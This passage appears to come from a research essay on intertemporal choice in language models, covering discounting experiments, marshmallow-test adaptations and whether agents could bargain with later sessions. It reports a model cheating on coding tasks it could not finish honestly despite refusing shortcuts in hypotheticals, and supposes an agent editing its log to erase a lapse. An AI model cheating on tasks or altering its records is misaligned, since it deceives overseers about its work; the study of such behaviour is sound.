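The wording supports their interpretation. In their pilot study, the follow-up asked for "your honest responses for the same questions", which suggests that the first answers were not honest. But the experiment had no condition that repeated the questions without mentioning pressure, so it can't show how much repetition alone changed the answers. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's k as a fixed trait, but people might also change their answers if an experimenter asked again in this way.

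Instructions can also make models more patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt told them to focus on the future.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Two experiments adapted Mischel's marshmallow test so that the model chose repeatedly instead of once. At each of about 20 steps, which stood for minutes, it could eat one marshmallow and stop, or wait and get two at the end. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran this test 84,540 times with eight mostly older models, which ate the marshmallow before the end in 17.6 percent of runs. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran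 it 19,200 times with one small Gemini model, which did so in 24.1 percent.

The role researchers assigned to the model mattered most. In the larger experiment, the odds of giving in at any step were almost nine times higher for a model playing a child than for one playing an adult. In the Gemini experiment, nearly every run lasted to the end once the researchers removed both the character's age and its craving for sweets. Forcing the model to question itself before choosing made it much more likely to give in during the Gemini experiment and slightly more likely in the larger one. Seeing other agents' choices made the Gemini model more likely to give in but had no clear effect across the eight models in the larger experiment.

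Delay discounting doesn't explain the later failures. The two marshmallows get closer with every step while the single one is always available, so a model that has a fixed discount curve and waits at first should keep waiting. Yet in the larger experiment, about 11 percent of runs ended after the first minute, compared with 6.2 percent during it. Chance could account for many of the later failures, because language models choose their words partly at random. A 0.7 percent chance of giving in at each later step would be enough.

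The models' explanations changed over time, as people's might. Early explanations mostly mentioned craving, while later ones more often mentioned costs and benefits or fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think this is most likely because the models learned from human writing how people describe self-control, not because they ran short of any resource. They add that the task itself makes fatigue a more natural excuse after a long wait.

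Imitation could explain many of the money results too. None of the models would receive any money, and some of their answers mentioned this. In Ozer and Nti's pilot, a Qwen model chose every delayed reward, explaining that an AI has "no immediate financial need", then took the immediate one on 21 of 27 questions after the follow-up. In one run by Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive either, but then picked the $30. A model that produces a human-looking discount curve may be predicting what a person would choose. The curve can still matter if the model manages someone's savings, but it is weak evidence that the model itself prefers earlier rewards.

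### Could a language model bargain with itself?

None of these experiments tested whether a model's choice in one episode is part of a bargain with its choices in later episodes, so we can only reason about whether it could be. Ainslie's account suggests three requirements for such a bargain, and applying them leads to different conclusions for a model that starts each conversation afresh and an agent that keeps a lasting record of its work.

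| What a bargain needs | Model that starts afresh | Agent with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in later episodes | Usually none | Possible, if its goal spans them |
| Memory of precedents | Only within a conversation | Yes, if its records are reliable |
| Prediction of its own choices, affected by what it does now | Prediction possible, but a choice can't affect later conversations | Possible |

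A smoker has a stake in her later smoking because she will have to live with it. A chatbot choosing between imaginary sums has no comparable stake, but an agent that maintains a company's software for a year might. Suppose it can finish each week's task sooner by leaving the code untidy, which makes later tasks harder. If the agent's only goal in every session is the best result for the year, its sessions have nothing to bargain over. If it gives weight only to the current week's task, it has no reason to keep a bargain in any session. Bargaining becomes useful when the agent gives extra weight to the current task but still gives some to the rest of the year, as a β–δ discounter does.

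Memory lets one episode serve as a precedent for the next. In Ozer and Nti's follow-up condition, the model's earlier patient answers stayed in the conversation but did little to keep it patient. This is only weak evidence against bargaining, since nothing was at stake and the follow-up invited a change. An agent's log may fit Bénabou and Tirole's theory better than human memory does, because it can record exactly what the agent did but not the internal activity that led to it. But if an agent can edit its log, it can erase a lapse, so later sessions would have less reason to trust a clean record.

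Bratman's objection to Ainslie applies especially clearly to a model that starts each conversation without memory of others. Because the same program runs in every conversation, the model's choice in one is evidence of what it will choose in others. But the choice can't influence those conversations, because they have no access to it. Such a model would have a reason to set a good example only if it reasoned like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If a model has lasting memory, its choice today can also influence later ones, which recursive self-prediction requires.

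The agent also has to predict its own behavior reasonably well. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, although it had refused every shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas. If an agent's forecasts predict its behavior no better than those refusals did, they are a poor basis for a bargain with its later selves.

Very accurate forecasts could also weaken a bargain. A person learns about her willpower from a limited number of temptations, whereas an agent might be able to run many copies of itself on the same choice. If the agent has waited in 9 of 10 trials, one more lapse lowers its success rate from 90 to 82 percent, but if it has waited in 900 of 1,000, the rate falls only to 89.9 percent. With so many trials, one lapse would be unlikely to start a relapse, but the prospect of a relapse would also do little to keep the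 agent patient.

An experiment could test this by giving an agent a long series of tasks in which it can repeatedly save effort in ways that make later sessions more difficult. Using effort instead of money would make it harder for the agent to copy familiar human answers. The experimenters would vary whether later sessions could read a record of the agent's choice. If the agent took more care when they could, it might be treating the choice as a precedent, or it might just be behaving well because people might read the record. A third group, in which people but not later sessions could read the record, would help separate these explanations.
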